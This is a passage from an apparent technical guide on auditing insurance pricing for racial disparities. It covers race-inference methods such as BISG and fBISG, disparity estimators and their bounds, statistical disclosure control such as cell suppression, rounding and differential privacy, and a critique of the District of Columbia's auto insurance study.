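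Both calculations use the same probabilities and differ only in their assumptions. Weighting assumes that Black and white customers with the same surname pay the same premium. The surname comparison assumes that, among customers of the same race, surname makes no difference to the premium.

Cory McCartan and four co-authors built a statistical model on this idea in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) and called it BIRDiE, for Bayesian Instrumental Regression for Disparity Estimation. It starts from BISG probabilities and assumes that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people who share the same race, location and other recorded characteristics. In their tests, it estimated disparities substantially better than existing methods.

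*Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* acknowledges that discrimination based on names would break the assumption, especially where the racial categories are broad. For example, if Chinese American and Vietnamese American customers pay different premiums, surname predicts price within the category "Asian". A claims system that reads the customer's name could also break the assumption. The assumption is easier to accept for a conventional pricing formula, which never uses the name.

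Fisher and colleagues, affiliated with the software vendor Stratyfy, offer a simpler version, an ordinary regression of the outcome on the race probabilities. If the probabilities come from BISG, this requires that neither surname nor address affects the outcome except through race. Car insurers charge by address, so their prices violate that condition. Using surnames alone avoids the problem but needs many more customers for a stable estimate. In a simulation, when location had a direct effect of around 30 percentage points, the regression was less accurate than the simple methods it was meant to replace.

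The researchers tested the approach on 54,248 mortgage applications from Los Angeles in 2023. Lenders approved Black applicants 86.9% as often as white ones. The typical error in estimating that ratio was 10.6 percentage points with weighting and 2.2 with the regression. The comparison favors the regression, because it also started from a better guess at the applicants' racial mix, based on their incomes. Weighting started from the general population, which is 45% Hispanic, compared with 17% of the applicants. The public file has no surnames, so the researchers drew artificial ones that depended only on race, which guaranteed that the key assumption about surnames held. They studied only approvals and left prices to future work.

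*Coarsening Latent-Class Probabilities* (Kurbucz, 2026) provides a test with real surnames. The study counted how many of the November general elections from 2016 to 2024 each of 464,700 voters in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, had voted in. The race probabilities came from the census surname list alone, and the regressions compared people in the same precinct. The gaps below are in standard deviations of turnout.

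| Compared with white voters | Self-reported race | Regression on probabilities | Hard labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | −0.076 | −0.011 | −0.040 |
| Hispanic | −0.551 | −0.520 | −0.454 |
| Asian | −0.525 | −0.524 | −0.428 |

The regression on probabilities estimated the two large gaps much better than hard labels did, but it recovered only about a seventh of the small gap for Black voters, while hard labels recovered half. This is a problem for insurance audits, which often centre on Black customers. Kurbucz attributes the remaining error to a national surname list that does not exactly fit one county.

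Hard labels also make an estimate look more certain than it is. In one of Kurbucz's simulations, the 95% confidence interval from hard labels was 39% narrower than the one from the full probabilities and contained the true value only 1% of the time. How much hard labels distort the estimate depends on the probabilities and the factors held constant, so an auditor can estimate the distortion without knowing anyone's race. But the auditor can treat it as error relative to the true gap only if the probabilities are sound.

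Using more data about each customer to infer race can make the measured gap less accurate. In a second test, Kurbucz inferred race in US census data from occupation, family relationship, region and other details, then estimated differences in the chance of a high income. For one combination of groups, the estimate was −0.58, compared with −0.08 using recorded race. Occupation helps predict race, but it also affects income directly. An insurer that added credit or purchasing data to BISG would run the same risk.

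#### Raking

Greengard and Gelman's calibrated BISG uses raking to correct for BISG's assumption that surname and location are unrelated within a racial group. Raking starts with an estimated table of people by surname, area and race. It scales the entries to match one set of known totals, such as the number of people of each race in each area, then scales them again to match another, such as the number with each surname in each area, and repeats these steps until the table matches all the known totals.

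Raking improves only the probabilities, even when the totals describe the insurer's own customers. In the example with two surnames, the probabilities were perfectly calibrated, but weighting gave an estimate of $25 for a $100 gap. An auditor who rakes the probabilities still has to choose an estimator and defend its assumption.

#### A sample of self-declared answers

An auditor can measure the errors directly by asking some customers for their race, but knowing how often the labels are wrong is not enough on its own to correct the measured gap. In North Carolina, mixing people of different races under the same label would by itself shrink the Black-white gap to 64% of its true size. An auditor who knew this might divide the measured $3.421 by 0.64 and report a gap of about $5.30, which is twice the true gap.

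The auditor should instead compare the gaps measured by inferred and declared race. Suppose that among the customers who answered, the gap is $60 by inferred race and $45 by declared race. If the gap by inferred race is $58 for the whole portfolio, subtracting the $15 difference gives a corrected estimate of $43. This works whatever causes the errors, including neighbourhood, provided that the people who answered resemble the rest. A random sample with few refusals meets that condition, while a small voluntary survey may not. The sample also has to contain enough people from each group, since any chance error in the $15 correction changes the estimate by the same amount.

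The auditor can use the same answers to test the assumptions behind the other repairs, by checking whether the probabilities are well calibrated and whether surname still predicts the premium among customers of the same declared race in the same area. Kurbucz recommends running both checks, because recalibrating the probabilities doesn't remove a remaining link between surname and premium. In a test on land-cover data, recalibration removed nearly all the measured miscalibration but made the final estimates worse. Li (2026), whom Kurbucz cites, uses a validation sample to calculate bounds without any assumption about how the classifier works.

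### What defenders of inference can still claim

Defenders of inference can still argue that errors about individuals often shift the measured gap in a predictable direction, even though they don't reliably cancel out in an average. The formula for weighting shows that this method gives a lower bound on the gap if, among people with the same names and addresses, group B pays at least as much as group A. A regression on the probabilities gives an upper bound if, within each group, people whose names and addresses suggest group B pay at least as much as the others.

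Both conditions are plausible for car insurance in much of the United States. Black customers may pay more than white neighbours because of credit scores, and the Michigan analysis found much higher base rates in areas where Black residents were concentrated. If the conditions hold and the probabilities are well calibrated, the true gap lies between the two estimates. Xin and colleagues report that Elzayn and colleagues (2025) bounded racial disparities in US tax audits.

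The ceiling can be useless when the probabilities are vague. In the third lending example, it is an impossible 135 percentage points. The floor is more useful. If weighting shows that Black customers pay $50 more, an insurer cannot dismiss the result just because BISG mislabels people, since the usual errors would have made the gap look smaller. The insurer would have to show that its Black customers pay less than white customers with similar names and addresses, or that the probabilities do not fit its portfolio. It is best placed to collect the declared data that would settle either point.

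Inference also did reasonably well at the cruder task of finding which groups pay more. In North Carolina, the inferred labels gave the right direction for all four groups, with and without adjustment, and every estimate was within about a third of the correct size. That might be accurate enough to decide which insurers to examine more closely, but not to apply a rule like the one in Colorado's draft, where an insurer's obligations depend on whether a price difference is above or below 5%. For example, a 30% overestimate would turn a true difference of 4% into 5.2%.

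## When groups are too small to publish: cell suppression and its alternatives

An audit by group usually produces a table in which some numbers will be small. If an insurer declined three applicants from one minority in one region, publishing that figure may reveal something private about them to their neighbours or colleagues. Statistical offices have worked on this problem for decades, under the name statistical disclosure control. Their methods remove or blur figures, which also makes gaps between groups harder to see, usually most of all for the smallest groups.

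### How a small number exposes a person

The UK's Government Analysis Function, which guides civil servants who publish statistics, gives the example of a table of women claiming benefits in a small area. Only one is aged 16 to 24, and she claims sickness benefit. Anyone who knows a claimant of that age can learn from the table which benefit she gets. A total of two protects claimants little better, because each woman can rule herself out and learn which benefit the other gets.

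Statisticians call it attribute disclosure when a reader learns a new fact about someone from the data, and identity disclosure when a reader merely recognises a person in it. *Statistical Policy Working Paper 22*, the US federal guidance, generally does not count recognition in a table as a disclosure unless it also reveals something confidential. In an insurance audit, the confidential fact might be the person's group, or that the insurer declined them or suspected them of fraud.

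The danger also depends on what share of a group's applicants the insurer declined. If 40 members of a group applied and the insurer declined three, a neighbour who knows that one of them applied learns only that the chance of a refusal was 7.5%. If only three applied and the insurer declined all of them, the neighbour learns that this person was refused. The same happens if the insurer declined all 30 applicants from a group in one town, although 30 is not a small number. The *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* (Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2025) calls this group attribute disclosure and describes it as much neglected.

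No publisher can rule out every disclosure of this kind. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Suppression vs. Random Rounding Disclosure-Avoidance Alternatives* (1978) pointed out that a statistic showing that a block is 100% Black reveals the race of everyone who lives there.

A small cell is less revealing if the auditor inferred each person's group, because some of the people in it may belong to another group. The Government Analysis Function lists imputed data among the things that leave a reader unsure. But the cell still counts real refusals, and a neighbour who draws the wrong conclusion about someone's race can also do harm.

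### Which cells are unsafe

The simplest test is the threshold rule, which treats a cell as unsafe if fewer than a set number of people contribute to it. Hundepool and colleagues give three as the usual minimum, because in a cell of two, each person can subtract their own figure from the total to find the other's. Some US agencies require five. The Department for Education's *Statistical disclosure control policy for DfE data* describes a threshold of ten at the Office for National Statistics' Secure Research Service, where approved researchers work on confidential data.

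A threshold is not enough for totals of money, where one large payment can make up most of the total. The dominance rule treats a cell as unsafe if its n largest contributions add up to more than k% of the total. The p% rule asks how closely the second-largest contributor could estimate the largest contribution. Write X for the total and x₁ and x₂ for the two largest contributions. The cell is unsafe if

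X − x₁ − x₂ < (p ÷ 100) × x₁.

Suppose an insurer paid ten claimants $100,000 in total, including $50,000 to one and $49,000 to another. A dominance rule with n = 1 and k = 90 would allow the total to be published, because the largest payment is only half of it. But the person who got $49,000 can subtract it from the total and conclude that nobody else got more than $51,000, which is within 2% of the largest payment. A p% rule with p = 10 would flag the cell as unsafe, because the other eight payments total only $1,000, less than 10% of the largest payment. Hundepool and colleagues use the same figures to show the weakness of a dominance rule based on one contributor, and they recommend the p% rule.

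They also require the publisher to keep k or p secret, since a reader who knows p can narrow the estimate. In an audit, this secrecy prevents outsiders from checking whether the insurer applied the rule correctly or used it as an excuse to withhold figures. Counts of refusals avoid this problem because each person adds exactly one to a count, so the insurer needs only a threshold, which it can publish.

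### Three refusals in the North

Suppose an insurer declined 172 applicants, divided by region and group as follows.

| Declined | Group A | Group B | Group C | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 40 | 12 | 3 | 55 |
| South | 30 | 15 | 20 | 65 |
| West | 25 | 18 | 9 | 52 |
| All | 95 | 45 | 32 | 172 |

The insurer declined 10% of applicants from groups A and B in every region. It declined 7.5% of group C's 40 applicants in the North, 20% of its 100 in the South and 15% of its 60 in the West, or 16% overall.

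With a threshold of five, the 3 is unsafe to publish. Withholding it is called primary suppression, but a reader can recover it by subtraction, since 55 − 40 − 12 = 3. The insurer therefore has to withhold other entries too, which is called secondary suppression. Hiding group B's figure for the North prevents a reader from calculating the 3 from the row, but not from the column for group C. The insurer has to hide four cells at the corners of a rectangle, here the 3, North B, West B and West C, so that each affected row and column has two blanks.

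Write c for the number of group C applicants declined in the North. The totals fix the other three blanks:

- North B = 15 − c
- West C = 12 − c
- West B = 15 + c

None of these numbers can be negative, so c can be anything from 0 to 12.

| What a reader can work out | Group A | Group B | Group C | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 40 | 3 to 15 | 0 to 12 | 55 |
| South | 30 | 15 | 20 | 65 |
| West | 25 | 15 to 27 | 0 to 12 | 52 |
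| All | 95 | 45 | 32 | 172 |

Group C's decline rate in the North therefore lies between 0% and 30%. Group A's rate there is 10% (40 of 400), so a reader cannot tell whether the insurer declined group C less often than group A or up to three times as often.

Anyone who learns the value of one of the four blank cells, perhaps from a separate report on the West, can calculate the other three. A reader could also guess that group B's rate in the North is 10%, as it is in the South, and get exactly 3 for group C, but could not confirm the guess from this table.

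The insurer also has to protect every related table. Suppose it suppresses the number of declined applicants, which is 3, but publishes that 40 people applied and 37 were approved. A reader can subtract to find the suppressed number. A reader can also calculate it from a published decline rate of 7.5% for 40 applicants.

### Choosing the extra blanks

Four different rectangles would protect the 3 in this table. All of them hide three extra cells, but they hide different numbers of refusals.

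| Extra cells hidden | Refusals in those cells | Possible values for the 3 |
|---|---|---|
| North B, West B, West C | 39 | 0 to 12 |
| North B, South B, South C | 47 | 0 to 15 |
| North A, West A, West C | 74 | 0 to 12 |
| North A, South A, South C | 90 | 0 to 23 |

An insurer that wants to hide as few refusals as possible would choose the first option, as in the example. The third is better for an audit because it keeps all of group B's figures in the table and leaves the range for group C unchanged. It hides some of group A's figures instead, but group A is large enough that its decline rate in the North could still be placed between 7.75% and 10.75%. Minimising the number of people hidden tends to put the extra blanks on small groups, which an audit is most likely to be about.

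In larger tables, choosing which cells to suppress by eye is risky. *Statistical Policy Working Paper 22* gives an invented table of delinquent children in four counties, grouped by the education of the head of the household. Nine cells are blank, with at least two in every row and column, but a reader can still recover one of the hidden numbers. Adding the totals for two counties and subtracting the totals for two education levels cancels the other blanks and leaves the hidden number, 1. The other eight blanks form two rectangles, and the exposed cell is the only blank that connects them.

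In a two-way table, a hidden cell is safe from exact recovery only if it lies on a closed loop of hidden, non-zero cells that alternates between moves along rows and columns. The exposed cell in the federal example is on no such loop.

The statistician Lawrence Cox applied discrete mathematics and linear optimisation to this problem in 1980. Modern software gives each cell i a cost wᵢ and a variable yᵢ, which is 1 if the cell is hidden and 0 if it is published. It then looks for the pattern with the lowest total cost,

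minimise Σ wᵢyᵢ,

on the condition that a reader cannot get too close to any sensitive number. To check a pattern, the software takes the reader's place and calculates the smallest and largest values of each sensitive cell that fit the published figures. If the range is too narrow, it rules out that pattern and tries again.

Even a table with 30 cells has more than a billion possible patterns of hidden cells, so the software adds conditions only as needed. Exact solutions still take too long for very large tables, so τ-ARGUS, a free program that statistical offices use, also offers faster methods that may hide more than necessary. One starts with the broadest totals and works down to the details, and another tests rectangles around each sensitive cell.

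According to Hundepool and colleagues, users of τ-ARGUS can adjust how strongly the program avoids hiding a cell, or forbid hiding it altogether. An auditor could therefore set it to hide the majority's figures in preference to those of minority groups. Because the best pattern of hidden cells is hard to find, Dulá, Fagan and Massell (2004), writing for the US Census Bureau, considered controlled tabular adjustment instead. This method replaces sensitive numbers with others a safe distance away, then makes small changes elsewhere so that the table still adds up.

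### Hiding a disparity by slicing the data

Suppression affects small groups most, because they have the most small cells. In the example, a reader can see group C's decline rate in only one of the three regions. If the auditor also divided applicants by sex or disability, they would have to suppress most of the remaining figures for group C but could still publish most of group A's.

An insurer could exploit this by reporting group C's 32 refusals by region and month, which would spread them over 36 cells, an average of less than one per cell. With a threshold of five, it could blank nearly all the cells and say truthfully that it was protecting privacy. If it also left out the yearly totals, nobody outside the company could work out that it refused 16% of group C and 10% of everyone else. Hundepool and colleagues describe the same loss in business statistics, where one blank makes a whole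 sector's figure unrecoverable if the publisher omits the total.

A regulator can prevent most of this by setting the table's layout before insurers see their results and requiring them to publish totals for each group. Insurers may still suppress detailed cells, but readers can compare the groups overall. The regulator should also ask insurers how many cells they suppressed and what rule they applied.

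The Royal College of Paediatrics and Child Health used to suppress any result based on fewer than five people. Its *Managing data disclosure risks in public reports and dashboards* replaces this automatic cut-off with an assessment of each dataset and how it is presented. An assessor might allow an insurer to publish the 3 in the North, since it comes from a group of 40 applicants and does not reveal why anyone was refused. But case-by-case judgement makes it easier for an insurer to withhold an embarrassing number, so someone independent should decide.

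### Merging groups, years and insurers

Merging is easy to understand and leaves the remaining counts exact. If the auditor combines groups B and C, the table shows 15 refusals in the North instead of 12 and 3. But the combined decline rate of 11.8% hides the difference between group B's 10% and group C's 16%. The FCA accepted a similar loss of detail when it combined Asian, Black, mixed and other residents in its main analysis of motor premiums.

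Merging regions is less harmful here. In the North and West combined, the refusal rate is 12% for group C (12 of 100 applicants) and 10% for group A. The reader loses the regional detail but still sees a separate rate for each group.

Merging categories may not protect anyone if their values are too similar. *Statistical Policy Working Paper 22* describes a table of monthly benefit payments by county. In one county, both recipients got between $40 and $59, and in another, all 16 got between $40 and $79. Social Security rules did not allow a table to reveal someone's benefit to within $50. Combining these two counties would still put everyone between $40 and $79, so the solution was to combine each with a county that had a wider spread of payments.

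Two tables with slightly different categories can also undo each other's protection. In an example from Hundepool and colleagues, one table counts six men who work less than 20 hours a week, and another counts seven who work less than 25. A reader who subtracts one count from the other finds one man who works 20 to 24 hours. An insurer that changes an age band from "under 25" to "under 26" between reports takes the same risk.

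Pooling several years of data keeps the groups separate. If the insurer declined three members of group C in the North each year, five years would give 15 refusals among 200 applicants, enough to pass even a threshold of ten. However, insurers update their models, so a five-year average could hide a problem that began last month or make one that the insurer has already fixed look current. The insurer also has to avoid publishing totals for both 2021 to 2025 and 2021 to 2026, since the difference between them is the figure for 2026.

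A regulator can instead pool data from several insurers, which gives a quick picture of the market but may hide the worst company. Suppose ten insurers each get the same number of applications from group C. Nine decline 10% of them and one declines 30%. The pooled rate is 12%, which doesn't show that one insurer is an outlier. Pooling can also create a gap that no insurer is responsible for. If members of group C apply mostly to strict insurers, their pooled decline rate will be higher even if every insurer treats all groups alike. The regulator should therefore calculate the gap within each insurer before averaging.

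Companies may also need protection in a pooled table. If only two insurers sell a product in a region, each can subtract its own figures from the total and learn the other's. The dominance and p% rules apply to such a table even when it counts refusals, because each insurer contributes many refusals.

### Rounding

Rounding avoids blanks by making every number slightly uncertain. If the insurer rounds each number in the example to the nearest multiple of five, group C's 3 in the North becomes 5. But separately rounded entries may not add up to their rounded totals, and a reader can sometimes use the differences to work out the original numbers.

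Random rounding makes recovery harder. A 3 has a 60% chance of becoming 5 and a 40% chance of becoming 0, so it is still 3 on average. Controlled rounding rounds each number up or down so that the table adds up. The following is one valid result for the example.

| Declined, rounded | Group A | Group B | Group C | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 40 | 10 | 5 | 55 |
| South | 30 | 15 | 20 | 65 |
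| West | 25 | 20 | 10 | 55 |
| All | 95 | 45 | 35 | 175 |

A reader who knows the method can infer that the 5 stands for a number from 1 to 9. Group C's decline rate in the North is then between 2.5% and 22.5%, a narrower range than suppression gave, but every other figure becomes uncertain. Group A's rate in the North could be from 9% to 11%, which is probably precise enough for most purposes.

Hundepool and colleagues consider controlled rounding generally the most effective method for tables of counts, though it is hard to apply to large sets of linked tables. The insurer must also calculate its published rates from the rounded counts, because a reader who knew there were about 40 applicants could work out from an exact rate of 7.5% that the count was 3.

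Statistical offices also add small random errors to counts. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions does this in its online tool for benefit statistics, according to the department's *Data Confidentiality*. If the error changed each time, a reader could request the same count repeatedly and average the answers to estimate the true one. The cell key method, from the Australian Bureau of Statistics, prevents this. It gives every record a random number, adds up the random numbers for the records in a cell and uses the decimal part of the sum to select the error. The same group of people therefore has the same published count in every table.

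### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much a published result can depend on any one person. Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one includes an additional person. A method M that adds random noise is ε-differentially private if, for every set of possible results S,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S).

With ε equal to 1, no result can be more than about 2.7 times as likely with a person's record as without it. Smaller values of ε give stronger protection. The randomised spinner described earlier works on the same principle but adds the noise to each person's answer before anyone collects it.

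A standard method for counts is to add noise from a Laplace distribution centred on zero. With ε equal to 1, the noise is within 3 of zero 95% of the time. An error of 3 refusals shifts the decline rate by only 0.75 percentage points for group A in the North, which has 400 applicants. For group C, which has 40, it shifts the rate by 7.5 points, as much as the true rate itself. Although the method treats every person alike, its figures are least reliable for the smallest group.

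If the auditor adds the same noise to group C's overall count instead, the error is usually within 1.5 points, and the gap between 16% and 10% remains visible. An auditor who uses differential privacy should therefore decide in advance which comparisons matter most. Each additional release also weakens the protection. Ten separate results about the same people, each with ε = 1, together guarantee only as much privacy as a single result with ε = 10, which is almost none.

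The auditor can publish the exact noise formula without weakening the privacy guarantee, so readers can include the noise in their margins of error. This is an advantage over suppression, where the p% rule's parameters are hidden and readers have to guess at their effect.

### Analyse everything, then suppress

All these methods do much less damage if the auditor applies them after the analysis. Suppose the insurer blanks the 3 before sending its data, and the auditor then leaves the North out of group C's decline rate. The rate becomes 29 refusals among 160 applicants, or 18.1%, instead of the true 16%. If the insurer also hides the West, only the South is left, and the rate rises to 20%. If the auditor instead treats the missing 3 as zero but keeps the North's 40 applicants, the rate drops to 14.5%.

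The first two errors arise because the threshold applies to the number of refusals, so it tends to remove the places where the insurer refused few people. More data suppressed in the same way would not fix this. An auditor who has to leave out small regions should choose them by the number of applicants, which does not depend on what the insurer decided.

An auditor can avoid the problem by working in a secure setting. The UK Data Service describes one where analysts work on the full confidential data in a controlled environment and can take out results only after someone has checked them for disclosure risk. The auditor would see the count of 3, use it to calculate the gaps and adjustments, and publish only the figures that pass the check. Project Lighthouse, by contrast, altered Airbnb's data before the analysis.

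Checkers can allow exceptions to a threshold. At the Secure Research Service, a researcher can request an exception to the threshold of ten by explaining why a smaller count is safe, and the data owner decides. The Department for Education says that when researchers combine datasets, the strictest set of rules applies. If an auditor links insurance records to self-declared ethnicity data from another organisation, that organisation's rules may therefore determine what the auditor can publish.

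*Quantitative Data*, a guide for people who check research outputs, classes tables of counts as unsafe and coefficients from statistical models as safe, which means the coefficients need less checking. The adjusted gap from a regression can therefore often leave a secure setting when the table behind it cannot. But *Statistical Policy Working Paper 22* warns about regressions that contain only indicators for every combination of categories. A regression of refusals on each combination of group and region would reproduce the decline rates in the example exactly, including the 7.5%.

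The drawback of a secure setting is that the public has to trust the auditor, because outsiders cannot recalculate a gap from numbers they cannot see. A second auditor with access to the same data could repeat the analysis, and the first could publish the code without the data.

### Zeros and noise in the census

An auditor who uses BISG depends on tables that the Census Bureau has already altered to protect people's privacy. In the 1990, 2000 and 2010 censuses, the Bureau swapped some households' records between areas. For the 2020 census, it added noise under a system based on differential privacy. These changes matter most where few members of a group live.

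Wrong zeros cause the most trouble because BISG then gives everyone in the area a zero probability of belonging to the group, as in the earlier Hernandez example. Appel and colleagues point out that a wrong zero is always an undercount, so these errors do not cancel out across areas.

Imai and colleagues measured the problem with voter files from six Southern states, which contain about 38 million people, most of whom had stated their race. Nearly a million of them lived in a census block where the 2010 census had counted nobody of their race. This was true of 20% of Asian voters, 5% of Hispanic voters, 4% of Black voters and fewer than 1% of white voters. Some people had moved since the census, and the census had missed others. The 2010 figures predate the newer privacy system, so the study does not show how many zeros that system creates.

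These errors can also distort a measured gap. An Asian customer in a block with no recorded Asian residents will count as a member of another group. The customers who still count as Asian therefore live disproportionately in areas with more Asian residents. If prices differ between those areas and others, the estimate for Asian customers will be wrong.

The correction, fully Bayesian BISG or fBISG, treats the true racial mix of each block as unknown and the census count as evidence about it. Write Nᵣ for the number of people of race r that the census counted in the block, and nᵣ for the number of other customers in the insurer's file who live there and currently have race r in the calculation. For a customer with surname s,

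P(r) is proportional to P(s | r) × (Nᵣ + nᵣ + 1).

Ordinary BISG uses Nᵣ alone. The added 1 comes from assuming, before looking at the counts, that every racial mix is equally likely. It keeps a group with a count of zero from automatically getting a probability of zero.

Suppose the census counted 50 white residents in a block and no Hispanic ones, and consider only these two groups. A customer there has a surname that is 100 times as common among Hispanic people as among white people. BISG multiplies 100 by 0 and gives her a zero probability of being Hispanic. fBISG adds 1 to each census count, so if the block has no other customers, the products are 100 × 1 for Hispanic and 1 × 51 for white, and her probability of being Hispanic is 66%. If fBISG currently labels two other customers in the block as Hispanic, her probability rises to 85%.

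Since nobody knows the other customers' races either, the computer starts with ordinary BISG estimates. It then goes through the file one person at a time, drawing a race from the formula and updating the counts after each draw. Imai and colleagues ran 1,500 rounds of this and discarded the first 500, which still reflected the starting values. A person's estimated probability of being Hispanic is the share of the remaining rounds in which the computer drew that race for them.

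One way to judge the improvement is to measure how often a random Asian voter has a higher estimated probability of being Asian than a random voter from another group. *Supplementary Materials for Addressing census data problems in race imputation* (Imai, 2022) gives a figure for BISG of 91% when Asian voters in blocks with a false zero are excluded, but 82% when they are included. The correction brought the figure for all voters back up to 91%. It also reduced the share of Asian voters assigned to another group from 50% to 40%, and adding more names from voter files reduced it to 30%.

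This is a substantial improvement, but three in ten Asian voters still got the wrong label. The added 1 can also matter a lot in a small block. With five racial groups, it effectively adds five imaginary residents, one from each group. They hardly change a block of 500 people, but in a block of ten they make up a third of the new total. This is less of a problem for an insurer with many customers in the block, because their surnames provide more evidence.

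Using larger areas is a simpler remedy. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* compared BISG probabilities based on different areas and found that census tracts did better than the much smaller blocks, probably because census errors matter more in small places. Counties did worst because county data are a poor guide to who lives on a particular street. Tracts are therefore a reasonable default for an auditor who does not use the correction.

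Survey data from the Census Bureau contain false zeros too. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Imputed Demographic Disparity Estimates* (2024) replaces each zero with 80 random values that fit the Bureau's published margin of error, and includes the resulting variation in the estimated gap. The auditor still doesn't know the true count, but avoids treating a doubtful zero as certain.

When a person's surname is missing from the census list, BISG relies almost entirely on the address. *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* (2026) trains a language-based model on the listed names and uses it to estimate the racial mix of people with unlisted names. It also reports that the 2020 census name data include common first names, so auditors who use BIFSG no longer have to rely on a list from mortgage applications.

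*Statistical Assessments of Representational Reforms* (2026) applied the corrected method to voters in Los Angeles because California does not record race when people register. An insurer could do the same with free software, but it should report which version it used, since the choice affects Asian customers far more than white ones.

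## What an auditor may truthfully conclude

The District of Columbia's study of auto insurance shows how hard it is to state an audit's result accurately. The District's insurance department, DISB, published its method and numbers in unusual detail, so readers can check its conclusions against the data and see that some are unsupported.

### The District's examination

DISB had reviewed several insurers' models and found no factor that directly introduced bias, but that review could not rule out unintentional bias. To examine outcomes, DISB then required every company selling private auto insurance in the District to submit data for 2019 to 2021, and hired ORCAA to analyse them. DISB's *Evaluating Unintentional Bias in Private Passenger Automobile Insurance* covers policies with one vehicle and one driver, which account for 64% of the District's auto policies and 54% of premiums. ORCAA inferred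 each driver's race with BIFSG and used hard labels.

| Inferred group | Average premium | Average premium, 2019–2020 subset | Average loss, same subset | Losses per $1 of premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | $705 | $710 | $256 | $0.36 |
| Black | $1,031 | $1,024 | $612 | $0.60 |
| Hispanic | $849 | $859 | $370 | $0.43 |
| Asian and Pacific Islander | $722 | $735 | $280 | $0.38 |

The raw gap between Black and white drivers was $326. ORCAA then ran a series of regressions, each with more allowed factors than the last. Controlling for four factors, including the driver's age and driving record, reduced the gap to $295. Adding marital status, coverage limits, policy year, whether the car was new and any earlier lapse in coverage reduced it to $271. Together, these factors explained $55, about a sixth of the gap. DISB had not collected credit scores, home ownership or the value of the car.

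The comparison with losses uses only 237,595 policies. DISB could not match claims to premiums for some insurers, and it left out policies written after 2020 because their claims were still coming in. In this subset, Black drivers paid $314 more than white drivers, but their claims cost insurers $355 more, 2.38 times as much as white drivers' claims. Under the cost standard, insurers did not overcharge Black drivers as a group, though this does not rule out a proxy effect.

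DISB used a different standard. It called premiums racially equitable if the difference between groups was small enough after it accounted for allowed factors. DISB deliberately set no threshold for "small enough", so it could report a gap but could not say whether the gap was too large.

### Which sentences the data support

| Statement in the examination report | Do the data support it? |
|---|---|
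| Inferred Black drivers paid $326 more than inferred white drivers | Yes, for policies with one vehicle and one driver |
| Black drivers' average losses were 2.38 times as high | Yes, by inferred race and for the subset with usable claims |
| A gap of $271 remained after DISB accounted for factors including claim history | Only in part, because the regression left out claim history |
| There is no evidence that Black and Hispanic drivers are more accident-prone | No |
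| Credit scores and homeowner discounts may explain some of the gap | This is a reasonable hypothesis, but DISB had no data to test it |
| Black drivers face a $35 "penalty" in the next policy period | No, most of it could be a by-product of the regression |

The statement about accidents contradicts DISB's own charts. Black drivers had more than twice as many claims as white drivers, and both Black and Hispanic drivers had more minor violations or at-fault accidents. This is evidence of a difference in accidents, but it doesn't show that any group drives worse. As DISB points out, wealthier people can pay for some damage without filing a claim, and are more likely to park off the street and drive on good roads. Police may also enforce traffic laws unevenly. DISB could truthfully have said that claims differed and that it did not know why.

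DISB could not see most drivers' earlier claims, so it separately estimated that a claim raises the next premium by about $30. Even if Black drivers averaged 0.2 more claims each, that difference would explain only $6 of the gap. However, the estimate held the previous premium constant, and that premium may already have included surcharges for older claims, so the full effect of claim history could be larger.

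The same analysis found a $35 "penalty", the extra amount Black drivers paid in the next period after DISB accounted for their last premium and claims. This does not show that insurers raised Black drivers' premiums by $35 more than white drivers', because each dollar of the last premium adds only about 91 cents to the premium the regression predicts. If the gap between the groups stayed at $326 and claims did not differ, the regression would still attribute about $30 of the gap to race.

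DISB corrected some wording after receiving comments. In an earlier draft, DISB called the $271 an "unexplained gap", described the allowed factors as causal, and concluded that Black drivers were "less profitable". The American Academy of Actuaries (2024) objected that few if any auto rating variables are causal, and warned against drawing conclusions about profit unless the premium and loss data were well aligned. The final version uses "explanatory factors" and describes Black drivers as "more costly". The Academy also noted that a higher average premium is not in itself a legal or actuarial harm.

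Readers still drew opposite conclusions from the study. The Consumer Federation of America (2024) wanted reforms to prevent the "marketplace unfairness that the study found". The National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies (NAMIC) replied that the study "simply does not support" unfair discrimination against protected groups. The Federation's statement assumes that a premium gap is unfair whatever the losses, while NAMIC's is accurate only under the cost standard. Carrier Management (2024) followed the study more closely, reporting that higher losses and poorer driving records helped explain the premiums, but that the reasons for those differences needed more research.

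### Four possible results

An auditor can avoid many of these problems by deciding beforehand how large a gap would matter and then distinguishing four results: a gap found, a gap of that size ruled out, an inconclusive finding, and a comparison that cannot be tested.

Suppose an insurer declines 10% of applicants in a very large comparison group, and the regulator has decided that a difference of five percentage points matters. The table shows what an auditor could conclude about a smaller group from a 90% confidence interval for the difference in decline rates.

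| Declined in the smaller group | Difference | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 of 2,000 | 10 points | 8.5 to 11.5 | Gap found, and it is large enough to matter |
| 320 of 2,000 | 6 points | 4.7 to 7.3 | Gap found, but it may be slightly under five points |
| 260 of 2,000 | 3 points | 1.8 to 4.2 | Gap found, but a gap of five points is ruled out |
| 220 of 2,000 | 1 point | −0.2 to 2.2 | Gap of five points ruled out |
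| 15 of 100 | 5 points | −0.9 to 10.9 | Inconclusive |
| Nobody's group is known | None | None | Not testable |

The third row shows that a gap can be real and still too small to matter. An auditor should report both facts.

A comparison is not testable if no outcome could have produced a finding. This happens when nobody has recorded the attribute or can infer it, as with religion at most insurers, and it can happen when a group is very small. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, calculate how many bad outcomes a group needs before its disadvantage is statistically significant. If 30% of everyone gets the bad outcome, at least six people in a group of ten must get it. If 90% do, even a group whose members all get it needs at least 35 people. So if an insurer asks 90% of its claimants for extra documents, an auditor could not show that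 it treats a group of 20 worse, even if it asked all 20.

For small groups, Ferrara and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval that treats every refusal rate as equally likely before updating on the data. If an insurer declined one of five applicants, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 4% to 64%. This is more useful than a bare 20% because it shows how uncertain an estimate from five applicants is.

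### Why "not significant" does not mean "no gap"

In a significance test, the auditor assumes there is no gap and rejects that assumption only if the data are surprising enough. The auditor can fail to reject it because the insurer treats the groups equally, or because there is too little data.

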